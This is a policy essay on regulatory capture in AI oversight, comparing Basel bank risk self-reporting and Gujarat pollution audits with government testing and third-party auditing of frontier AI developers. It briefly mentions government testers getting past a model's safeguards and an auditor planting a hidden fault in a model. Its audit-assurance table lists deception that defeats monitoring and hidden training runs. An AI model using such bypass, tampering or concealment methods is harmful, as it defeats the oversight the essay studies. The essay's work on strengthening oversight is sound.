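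Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, found that after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the figure it had reported (a breach) substantially more often in the next quarter. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital, which is large but not unusual, tripled the number of breaches. The summary of the published paper does not include that estimate. A poor model would also produce breaches, but there is no obvious reason for it to get worse just when the bank is short of capital.

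Market turmoil is a more serious alternative explanation, because it can reduce a bank's capital and cause unexpected trading losses at the same time. The problem was worst when the whole financial system was under strain. Begley and colleagues therefore used a feature of the Basel rules that makes the benefit of under-reporting change abruptly at a certain point. A bank trying to save capital would respond to that change, whereas the effects of turmoil should be unrelated to it. The reported figures were consistent with banks trying to save capital.

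These studies use different data and have different weaknesses, but in all of them reported risk is lower where banks gain more from reporting low figures. None of them shows that supervisors wanted to help the banks. Officials mostly faced the problem in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the expert knows more than the decision-maker and has different aims. Unlike the decision-maker in that model, they could check the forecasts later.

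### Comparisons, input limits and the output floor

Supervisors have responded by comparing banks' risk estimates with one another and with actual defaults. EU authorities run regular exercises in which banks estimate the risk of the same or similar portfolios, and the Basel Committee has a standard form on which banks publish their estimates next to the defaults that followed. Comparing banks with one another helps supervisors find one that is unusually optimistic, but they need the default data to find a problem that all the banks share.

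The Basel Committee's later reforms, known as Basel III, limit what banks can put into the formula. According to the committee, a bank may no longer use a probability of default (*PD*) below 0.05% for most borrowers, and it can't use the advanced version of the system at all for some kinds of borrowers. These limits rule out the most extreme estimates, but a bank could still report 0.5% for a company whose true risk is 1%.

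The output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets, the total on which required capital depends, first with its own models and then with the standard weights. If its models give less than 72.5% of the standard total, it must use 72.5% of the standard total instead. For a bank whose loans all had a standard weight of 100%, required capital could not fall below 5.8% of its lending.

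If all the bank's loans are two-and-a-half-year loans with a true *PD* of 1%, it should hold 7.4% in capital. Reporting a *PD* of 0.5% lowers the requirement to 5.6%, and the floor raises it only to 5.8%, recovering about an eighth of the missing capital. The floor would also raise the requirement for a bank that honestly reported a true *PD* of 0.25%, from the 4.0% given by the formula to 5.8%.

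The German figures suggest that this weakness matters in practice. The average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' models and about 62% for loans still under the standard approach. The first figure is about 80% of the second, so a 72.5% floor might not have affected the modelled loans, even though the banks' estimates for them were far too low. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans and the floor applies to a bank's total.

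The floor has also been delayed. Under the original timetable, summarised by the consultancy Management Solutions (2018), the full 72.5% would have applied from 2027. The EU's 2024 law set the floor at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, and does not raise it to 72.5% until 2030. In Britain, the Bank of England postponed the new rules, including the floor, until January 2027.

The United States already had a stricter limit, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 stops large banks from using their own models to go below the standard capital requirement. American regulators have taken longer over the rest of Basel III. In March 2026 they withdrew a 2023 proposal and issued a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposal had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December the Federal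 Reserve was still preparing the final rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

In a review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) argue for simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which ignores risk estimates and so can't be lowered by adjusting a model. But the 1988 rules were also simple, and they encouraged banks to pick the riskiest borrowers in each class. A simple minimum therefore works better alongside a risk-based requirement than in place of one. The review also found that banks had less freedom to bias their estimates where supervisors kept a greater distance from them. It found, too, that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks.

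### What carries over to AI self-assessment

An AI developer that writes its own safety report for the EU AI Office has an incentive similar to a German bank's, since a lower estimate of risk can save it money or time. The German evidence suggests that officials shouldn't rely on catching lies, because a developer's staff could report every test truthfully and still understate the danger, for example by looking harder for errors in alarming results than in reassuring ones. Approving the test method in advance would not solve this, just as approving the banks' models did not.

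The main difference is how soon anyone can discover the error. If a bank reports a 0.5% probability of default for 10,000 borrowers, about 50 should default in a year, but about 100 will if the true figure is 1%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. A recession might, but a few more years of data would usually show whether the reported figure was wrong.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90%, compared with 99.9% if the developer were right. Officials would therefore learn almost nothing from ten such years about which figure was correct, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. If the estimate were corrected only after a catastrophe, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

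Even banks, which can check their estimates of default risk against actual defaults, do not always correct them. German banks had to make this comparison every year, yet their estimates stayed too low throughout the five years of the study.

Basel also divides the work between regulators and banks. The committee set the confidence level and the formula itself, because nobody can check a once-in-a-thousand-years loss against experience. Banks estimate default rates, which supervisors can check. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, an AI developer chooses how much risk is acceptable and also measures whether its model stays within that limit. Officials could set the limit themselves and leave more of the measuring to developers.

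Some AI failures happen often enough to count. Before release, a developer could state how often it expects its filters to let through requests for help with weapons, and testers could compare that forecast with their own results. If its forecasts were repeatedly too low, officials would have reason to distrust its other estimates. Accurate forecasts would be less informative about catastrophes, because a developer can predict common failures well and still be wrong about a rare one.

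Companies' risk assessments are harder to compare in AI than in banking. Several banks lend to the same business, but each developer assesses its own model, and rivals rarely have enough access to repeat the work. Officials could ask several developers to assess the same open-weight model, which would show whose methods were more lenient. However, German banks' estimates were reasonably accurate when they didn't affect the banks' capital requirements, and a developer might also be more careful with a model it doesn't sell. Someone else has to run the same tests on the developer's own product to detect that bias.

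Governments could also copy the output floor by requiring certain safeguards for every frontier model, however safe its developer believes it to be. This would limit the harm from an optimistic assessment, but developers would have to pay for unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models. Bank supervisors could base their floor on standard weights they had used for decades. AI officials have only rough substitutes, such as the amount of computing used in training, which can't show whether a model can explain how to make a weapon.

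## Building expertise inside government

The FAA could take work back from Boeing only because it had inspectors able to do it. Bank supervisors can check a lender's models only as fast as their staff can read them. Several proposals would make government AI safety bodies more able to do and check technical work themselves.

| Proposal | Part of the expertise gap it addresses | Closest existing example |
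|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and faster hiring | Skilled people | UK AISI |
| Fixed-term posts | Skilled people, some private knowledge | US Tech Force, Build Canada Exchange |
| Levy on developers | Money for staff and computers | American drug regulation |
| Public computing | Computing power | British national programme, American pilot |
| Legal rights to models and documents | Access and private knowledge | EU AI Act |
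| Staff shared between countries | Skilled people | Joint British and American tests in 2024 |
| Waiting periods before joining a developer | None, but they discourage favours | American bank examiners |

### Pay and hiring

UK AISI pays researchers more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. They don't have to follow the rigid answer formats common in the civil service. The institute can sponsor visas, but security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A recruit from California may therefore have to wait years to work on the most secret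 tests.

These methods have attracted more than 100 technical staff. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Quebec institute Mila, recommends that other governments compare their technical salaries with private ones and raise them to competitive levels. Without a larger budget, though, higher pay means fewer staff. Based on IFP's estimate of staff costs, paying each person $100,000 more would cut the number of people the American centre can afford from 28 to 22.

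A House committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and raising the sum to $100 million, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately each year.

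Pour Demain's target for the EU is at least 160 supervisors by 2030, about four times the current staff of the AI Office's safety unit. At the salaries the Office advertised in 2025, another 120 people would cost roughly $7 million to $14 million a year before overhead. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle for the Commission than its slow hiring and its citizenship rule. The Office's workload may also grow. Christoph warned in May that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would put the Office in charge of many AI products built on a provider's own model.

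### Fixed-term posts

Some researchers who would never make a career in government might serve for two years. The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025, set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Its partners include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to consider its alumni for jobs and can nominate employees to take leave and serve. The recruits mostly modernise agencies' software, so the scheme does little for model testing. Canada has a smaller programme, the Build Canada Exchange, which aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance and science into the public service.

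Staff on short terms bring recent knowledge of how companies work, but they take it with them when they leave. A tester who needs three months to learn the job spends an eighth of a two-year term doing so. Von Knebel suggests explicitly requiring these staff to pass on their knowledge, for example by writing test methods that colleagues can run later. A testing body that copied the Tech Force would also need to keep a partner company's employees away from decisions about that company's models.

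### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers pay for their own supervision, and the sums would be small for them. If five frontier developers shared the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully staffed American centre would need, each would pay about $17 million, which is roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for ten hours of computing.

American drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Von Knebel notes that approvals became faster, but that more drugs later came off the market for safety reasons. The cause may be the review deadlines that came with the fees, rather than the fees themselves, because hurried reviewers can miss problems. But the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry whenever Congress renews the fees, which gives companies a say in how their regulator works. For AI, a legislature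 could avoid this by setting the levy by a formula based on revenue or computing power, so that no developer could reduce its payment by complaining about a test.

New York may offer an early test, because its RAISE Act places an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) names the act among the state laws that Congress should build on.

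### Public computing

The same House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computers, data and tools. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

The resource would help government testers mostly by training potential hires to study large models without working for a developer. In 2023 the task force that designed it estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is over $400 million a year, forty times the American centre's appropriation. Public computing on this scale can support experiments on small and medium-sized models, but it can't train a frontier model. The pilot has also relied partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft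 and OpenAI, so it hasn't made researchers fully independent of them.

Testers who handle secret information need secure machines as well. OpenAI has asked Congress to give the American centre access to classified computing, which would let officials run their most sensitive tests without using developers' servers.

### Legal rights to models and documents

Only a law can guarantee access to a model that its developer doesn't want to share. The EU has the strongest access rights, but it needs staff to use them. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

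The most detailed proposal in the United States comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its June blueprint would require frontier developers to submit models to the American centre before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's annotated commentary on the blueprint, says the centre could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. If developers submitted four models in a month and the centre could test only two, the other two could legally be released untested.

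The institute also found a weakness in the blueprint's reliance on tests that nobody has yet agreed on for dangers such as loss of control. The centre would develop these tests together with the companies it tests, so developers would still help decide what counted as a bad result, even though they would no longer decide whether officials saw a model. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

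### Staff shared between countries

Governments could lend one another testers instead of competing for the same few people. The European Commission has long borrowed officials from member states, which keep paying their salaries. The closest precedent for frontier models is from late 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) reports that the testers got past Claude's safeguards with methods anyone could find online.

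Sharing expertise between governments takes few resources and would help small countries most, but it depends on political trust. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and gave the reason "because they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1. A British tester on loan to Washington might see the model, but would probably need American permission to report on it to London.

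### Waiting periods

Von Knebel suggests that officials should wait at least two years before taking a job with a company they oversaw. The brief cites evidence that regulatory commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. A waiting period would give officials less reason to favour a company, because few companies would promise a job so far ahead.

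A two-year wait before joining a developer would also make hiring harder. Going by OpenAI's average stock-based pay, the wait could cost a tester $3 million, more than fifteen years' pay at the top of UK AISI's ordinary scale. Governments could pay people while they waited. If 20 UK AISI staff left for developers each year, 40 would be on paid leave at any time, at a cost of up to £5.8 million, or about 9% of its budget. That is affordable, but paying them would not keep their skills up to date.

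American bank supervision has a narrower rule. A senior examiner who recently spent at least two months in charge of examining a bank can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the agency. The rule works because examiners can join thousands of other banks. A tester at UK AISI may have worked on every leading developer's models within a year, so the same rule would come close to a general ban. Applying it only to the people who lead a test or sign its report would be more practical.

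### Why OpenAI wants a stronger tester

OpenAI has campaigned for the American centre more actively than most outsiders. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 Altman urged members of Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked them not to require companies to get approval before a release. OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for permanent funding and flexible hiring but states that developers "should remain responsible for deployment decisions".

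Crawford and Sobel's model helps explain this combination. With a bias of 0.05, a developer loses 0.018 on average when a regulator listens to its vague messages and then decides. If the regulator could find the right setting without help, the developer's loss would fall to 0.0025, because officials would no longer misjudge its AI models so badly. The public would gain too. But the developer would lose nothing if it made the decision itself. A company in this position should therefore want to keep the decision or, failing that, have a competent official make it, and OpenAI's proposals follow that order.

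OpenAI may also prefer this tester. It wanted the civilian centre, not the NSA, to lead the government's evaluations. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed a close relationship with it. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, gave a reason unrelated to that relationship. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing system.

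A respected federal tester would also strengthen OpenAI's case for overriding state laws, since Congress could say that the tester now covered the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the order matters because Congress can override state laws in a day, but the centre would need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. There might be a period when neither system works.

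A better-funded centre may still be a good idea, because competent testers would benefit the public even if they also benefited OpenAI. OpenAI's position has also changed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September, after the hacking incidents, for mandatory national rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates". To gauge how far its position has changed, lawmakers could ask whether failing such an evaluation would block a model's deployment.

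### Expertise and political independence

Expert officials who don't depend on developers can still depend on politicians. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Reuters reported that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office also made the request to keep new models from the British.

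There is no public evidence so far that the White House has softened a finding, which critics of the move feared it would. A test result that reaches the president's advisers quickly can also matter more than one that stays in the Commerce Department. There is little sign that the move will bring the centre more money, which supporters hoped it would. The president's budget asked for an increase, but it did so before the plan became public.

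The danger to the centre's independence is serious even if its testers are excellent. Suppose their typical error is 0.05 on the model's scale, but political pressure shifts their published conclusion by 0.15 in the industry's favour. The public's average loss is then 0.05² + 0.15², or 0.025, compared with 0.016 if officials listened to a developer with a bias of 0.05. A developer could also find it easier to persuade a few presidential advisers than dozens of specialists, so White House control could become a new route for regulatory capture.

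Better pay doesn't protect testers from political interference. Brookings proposed in 2025 that Congress establish the US centre permanently in law and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but if it only named the centre and set its budget, the White House could still direct the work. Congress could also set a fixed term for the director and require the centre to publish its results unless it states a security reason not to. The current director is serving in an acting role and has another full-time job. The AP drew a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and share the data with the public. Sharing the data makes it difficult to change a result unnoticed. UK AISI has no law to protect it, so a future minister could also restrict its reports.

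### Prospects for legislation

Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July, Obernolte and several colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to report incidents, assess catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

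Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but a bill would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

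A law that makes the American centre permanent and gives it more money is the most likely to pass, since both parties supported one in committee and OpenAI wants it. A power to block releases is much less likely to pass, because Trump's June order expressly rejected a licence requirement. Disagreement over state laws could delay either measure. A House draft from June would have suspended many state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and Democrats have less reason to accept a suspension now that they will control the agenda.

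In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first, so UK AISI will probably have more money throughout 2027 but no legal right to see a model. A British law would also face a problem that did not exist when the institute opened, because it could require an American developer to hand over a model before release while the White House was asking the company to wait.

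## Independent auditors and who pays them

A government that can't hire enough testers could require developers to give access to third-party auditors, who belong to neither the developer nor the government. Officials could then rely on the auditors' findings where they now rely on the company's own safety report. Illinois already requires annual audits, and the companies that signed the White House accord promised to use an external auditor. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer.

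### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare the developer's practices with the law, industry standards and its own policies. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

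The auditor would examine the whole company, because correct findings about one model can still be misleading. A developer may run a riskier version internally, loosen its filters after the audit, or protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed to theft. The auditor would also check who decides whether to release a model and how the company uses its computers, which could reveal an undisclosed training run.

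Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
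| 2 | Several months, with partial access to models' internal workings, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
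| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips themselves | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business if audits became compulsory.

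At level 1 the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than finding that the model can't. Such an audit would add an outsider's judgement to the company's account without replacing it.

Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and regulators would receive it "in some cases". The public would get a summary and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. METR has already done something similar for Anthropic, reading an uncut safety document and commenting publicly on whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. Officials would still depend on the company for the full report unless the law entitled them to it.

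### Keeping models safe from their auditors

Developers have good reason to worry about letting more people near their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper that Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- theft of enough knowledge to build a similar one
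- tampering with the model
- getting round its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that stays open after the work ends

The closest precedent is the accidental leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which ended up in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Even an outsider who can only ask a model questions could train a copy on its answers, as OpenAI suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing in 2025. A malicious auditor with permission to change a model, or a hacker using that auditor's password, could plant a hidden fault that affected every later user. Most of the paper's examples did not involve auditors, though, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

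They recommend matching the protection to the kind of access instead of restricting all access. An auditor would get only the access a test requires, and it would expire when the test ended. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. The same arrangements should prevent the developer from watching the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both sides in this way, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

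These precautions limit auditors, who see mainly what the company chooses to show when they work on its premises. At the higher levels of assurance, auditors would therefore compare records of computing use with the list of models they had been given, and would offer employees a protected way to report anything missing.

### Three ways to choose and pay an auditor

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Position in late 2026 |
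|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own auditor | The developer | The developer | Law in Illinois |
| Assigned auditor | A public body | A common fund | No known AI law uses it |
| Licensed verification body | Normally the developer, from organisations the state has approved | Normally the developer | Law in California, a study in Virginia, a pilot bill in Connecticut and a federal draft |

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the common practice of having companies hire their own auditors. It requires large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York had already required developers to report on safety, but not to undergo an annual audit. The EU's code of practice, like the Illinois law, leaves developers to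 find their own outside evaluators.

Companies have paid the auditors of their own accounts for decades, and some of those audits have failed badly. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. They would forbid any fee that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may still soften a finding. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each, which is above both limits.

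Under the licensing design, the state approves expert organisations, which then compete for work. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 813, on 30 August 2026. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state will set up a system to qualify and designate "independent verification organizations". CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

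Other governments have been more cautious. A Virginia bill proposed that the state's information technology agency license verification bodies (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but the law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only orders a commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026), the group that leads the campaign for this design. Fathom also announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. In Congress, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June would require large developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed bodies, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*.

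Licensing lets officials remove a bad auditor, and competition may produce cheaper and better tests. But competition could also make tests more lenient, because a developer that can choose among several licensed bodies has no reason to choose the strictest.

Assigning auditors would take that choice away. The European Commission comes closest to doing this. It can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and the provider can't veto them, but it does so only in particular cases. A common fund need not be large. Level 2 audits of ten developers would cost at least $10 million, about the same as the American centre's annual appropriation, and a levy on the developers could cover it. Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. However, some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their coverage altogether. Brundage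 and colleagues don't endorse a particular method, but they asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where the most polluting plants must send the environmental regulator a yearly audit based on three visits to measure air and water pollution. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The regulator certified auditors for two years at a time and could withdraw a certificate for false reporting. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

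Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
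2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

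Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

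The repeat checks showed that the plants' true emissions did not cluster just below the limit. This ruled out two explanations for the cluster of readings there. Plants might have been cleaning up only as much as they had to, which would be innocent, or officials might have set the limit where plants could easily meet it, which would be a sign of regulatory capture.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some misreporting remained, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the repeat checks found 14%.

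Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

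The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes also support one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if there were no repeat checks, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if plants chose their own auditors. The researchers estimated the total cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

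### Whether the result would carry over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system resembled the licensing design. The state certified expert auditors, who competed for clients and could lose their certificates, yet many of them filed false reports. California's licences may not keep verifiers honest either, unless the state also repeats some of their tests or stops developers from choosing the verifier. Some firms worked under both Gujarat's old and new systems, and their behaviour suggests that changing the incentives can improve an audit even when the auditors stay the same.

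But pollution is much easier to audit than a frontier model. Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart was good evidence of an error. Two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because one found a better way to set up the test. If officials paid AI auditors a bonus for results that matched a repeat test, an auditor might copy the checkers' usual method and ignore a better one that would have revealed a danger. Such a bonus would work better for failures that are common enough to count than for rare catastrophes.

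Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. An AI auditor would need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A public body could assign an auditor for, say, three years and then replace it, so that the auditor has time to learn but can't expect renewal.

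Honest reports reduced pollution because plants feared how the regulator would use them. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. The EU AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model after a bad audit, but UK AISI can only publish the finding or advise ministers. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and checkers might eventually collude.

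### Auditors who used to work for developers

Critics can object that private auditors would come from the same companies as the government's own experts. The supply of people is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers.

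The paper proposes barring anyone with a direct shareholding in a developer from leading its audit, and requiring waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. Recent employees could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. To enlarge the pool of auditors, the paper suggests training university researchers and bringing in computer security testing firms. These rules address money and future jobs better than a shared outlook. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, but a former developer employee who sincerely thinks the industry's methods are sound may not change their conclusions because someone else is paying.

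Auditors paid from a common fund would still need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, as evaluators do now, so they might avoid a harsh finding even if the company paid them nothing. Only a legal right of access would remove that pressure. Compulsory audits could also worsen the government's shortage of testers, because audit firms would compete for them and could pay more than the civil service.

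### Who checks the auditor

Officials who can't judge a developer's safety report may also be unable to judge an auditor's. Brundage and colleagues accept that a purely private system would be inadequate. They want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body would pay more than the government does, set standards, repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

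Such a body would need skilled staff, but far fewer than it would take to audit every developer. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 50 tests and officials repeat ten of the tests, chosen at random. If five of the 50 results are badly wrong, officials have a 69% chance of rechecking at least one of them. If ten are badly wrong, the chance rises to 92%.

Repeating an auditor's tests would not show officials whether the auditor had chosen the right ones. An audit can be accurate and still leave out the model's most dangerous ability, or measure the company against a safety policy that is too weak. The government has to decide which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable, or auditors and developers will decide instead. Officials would also need access to the same version of the model to repeat a test. Without it, they would have to hire a second auditor to check the first, and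 both might be hoping for work from the same developer.
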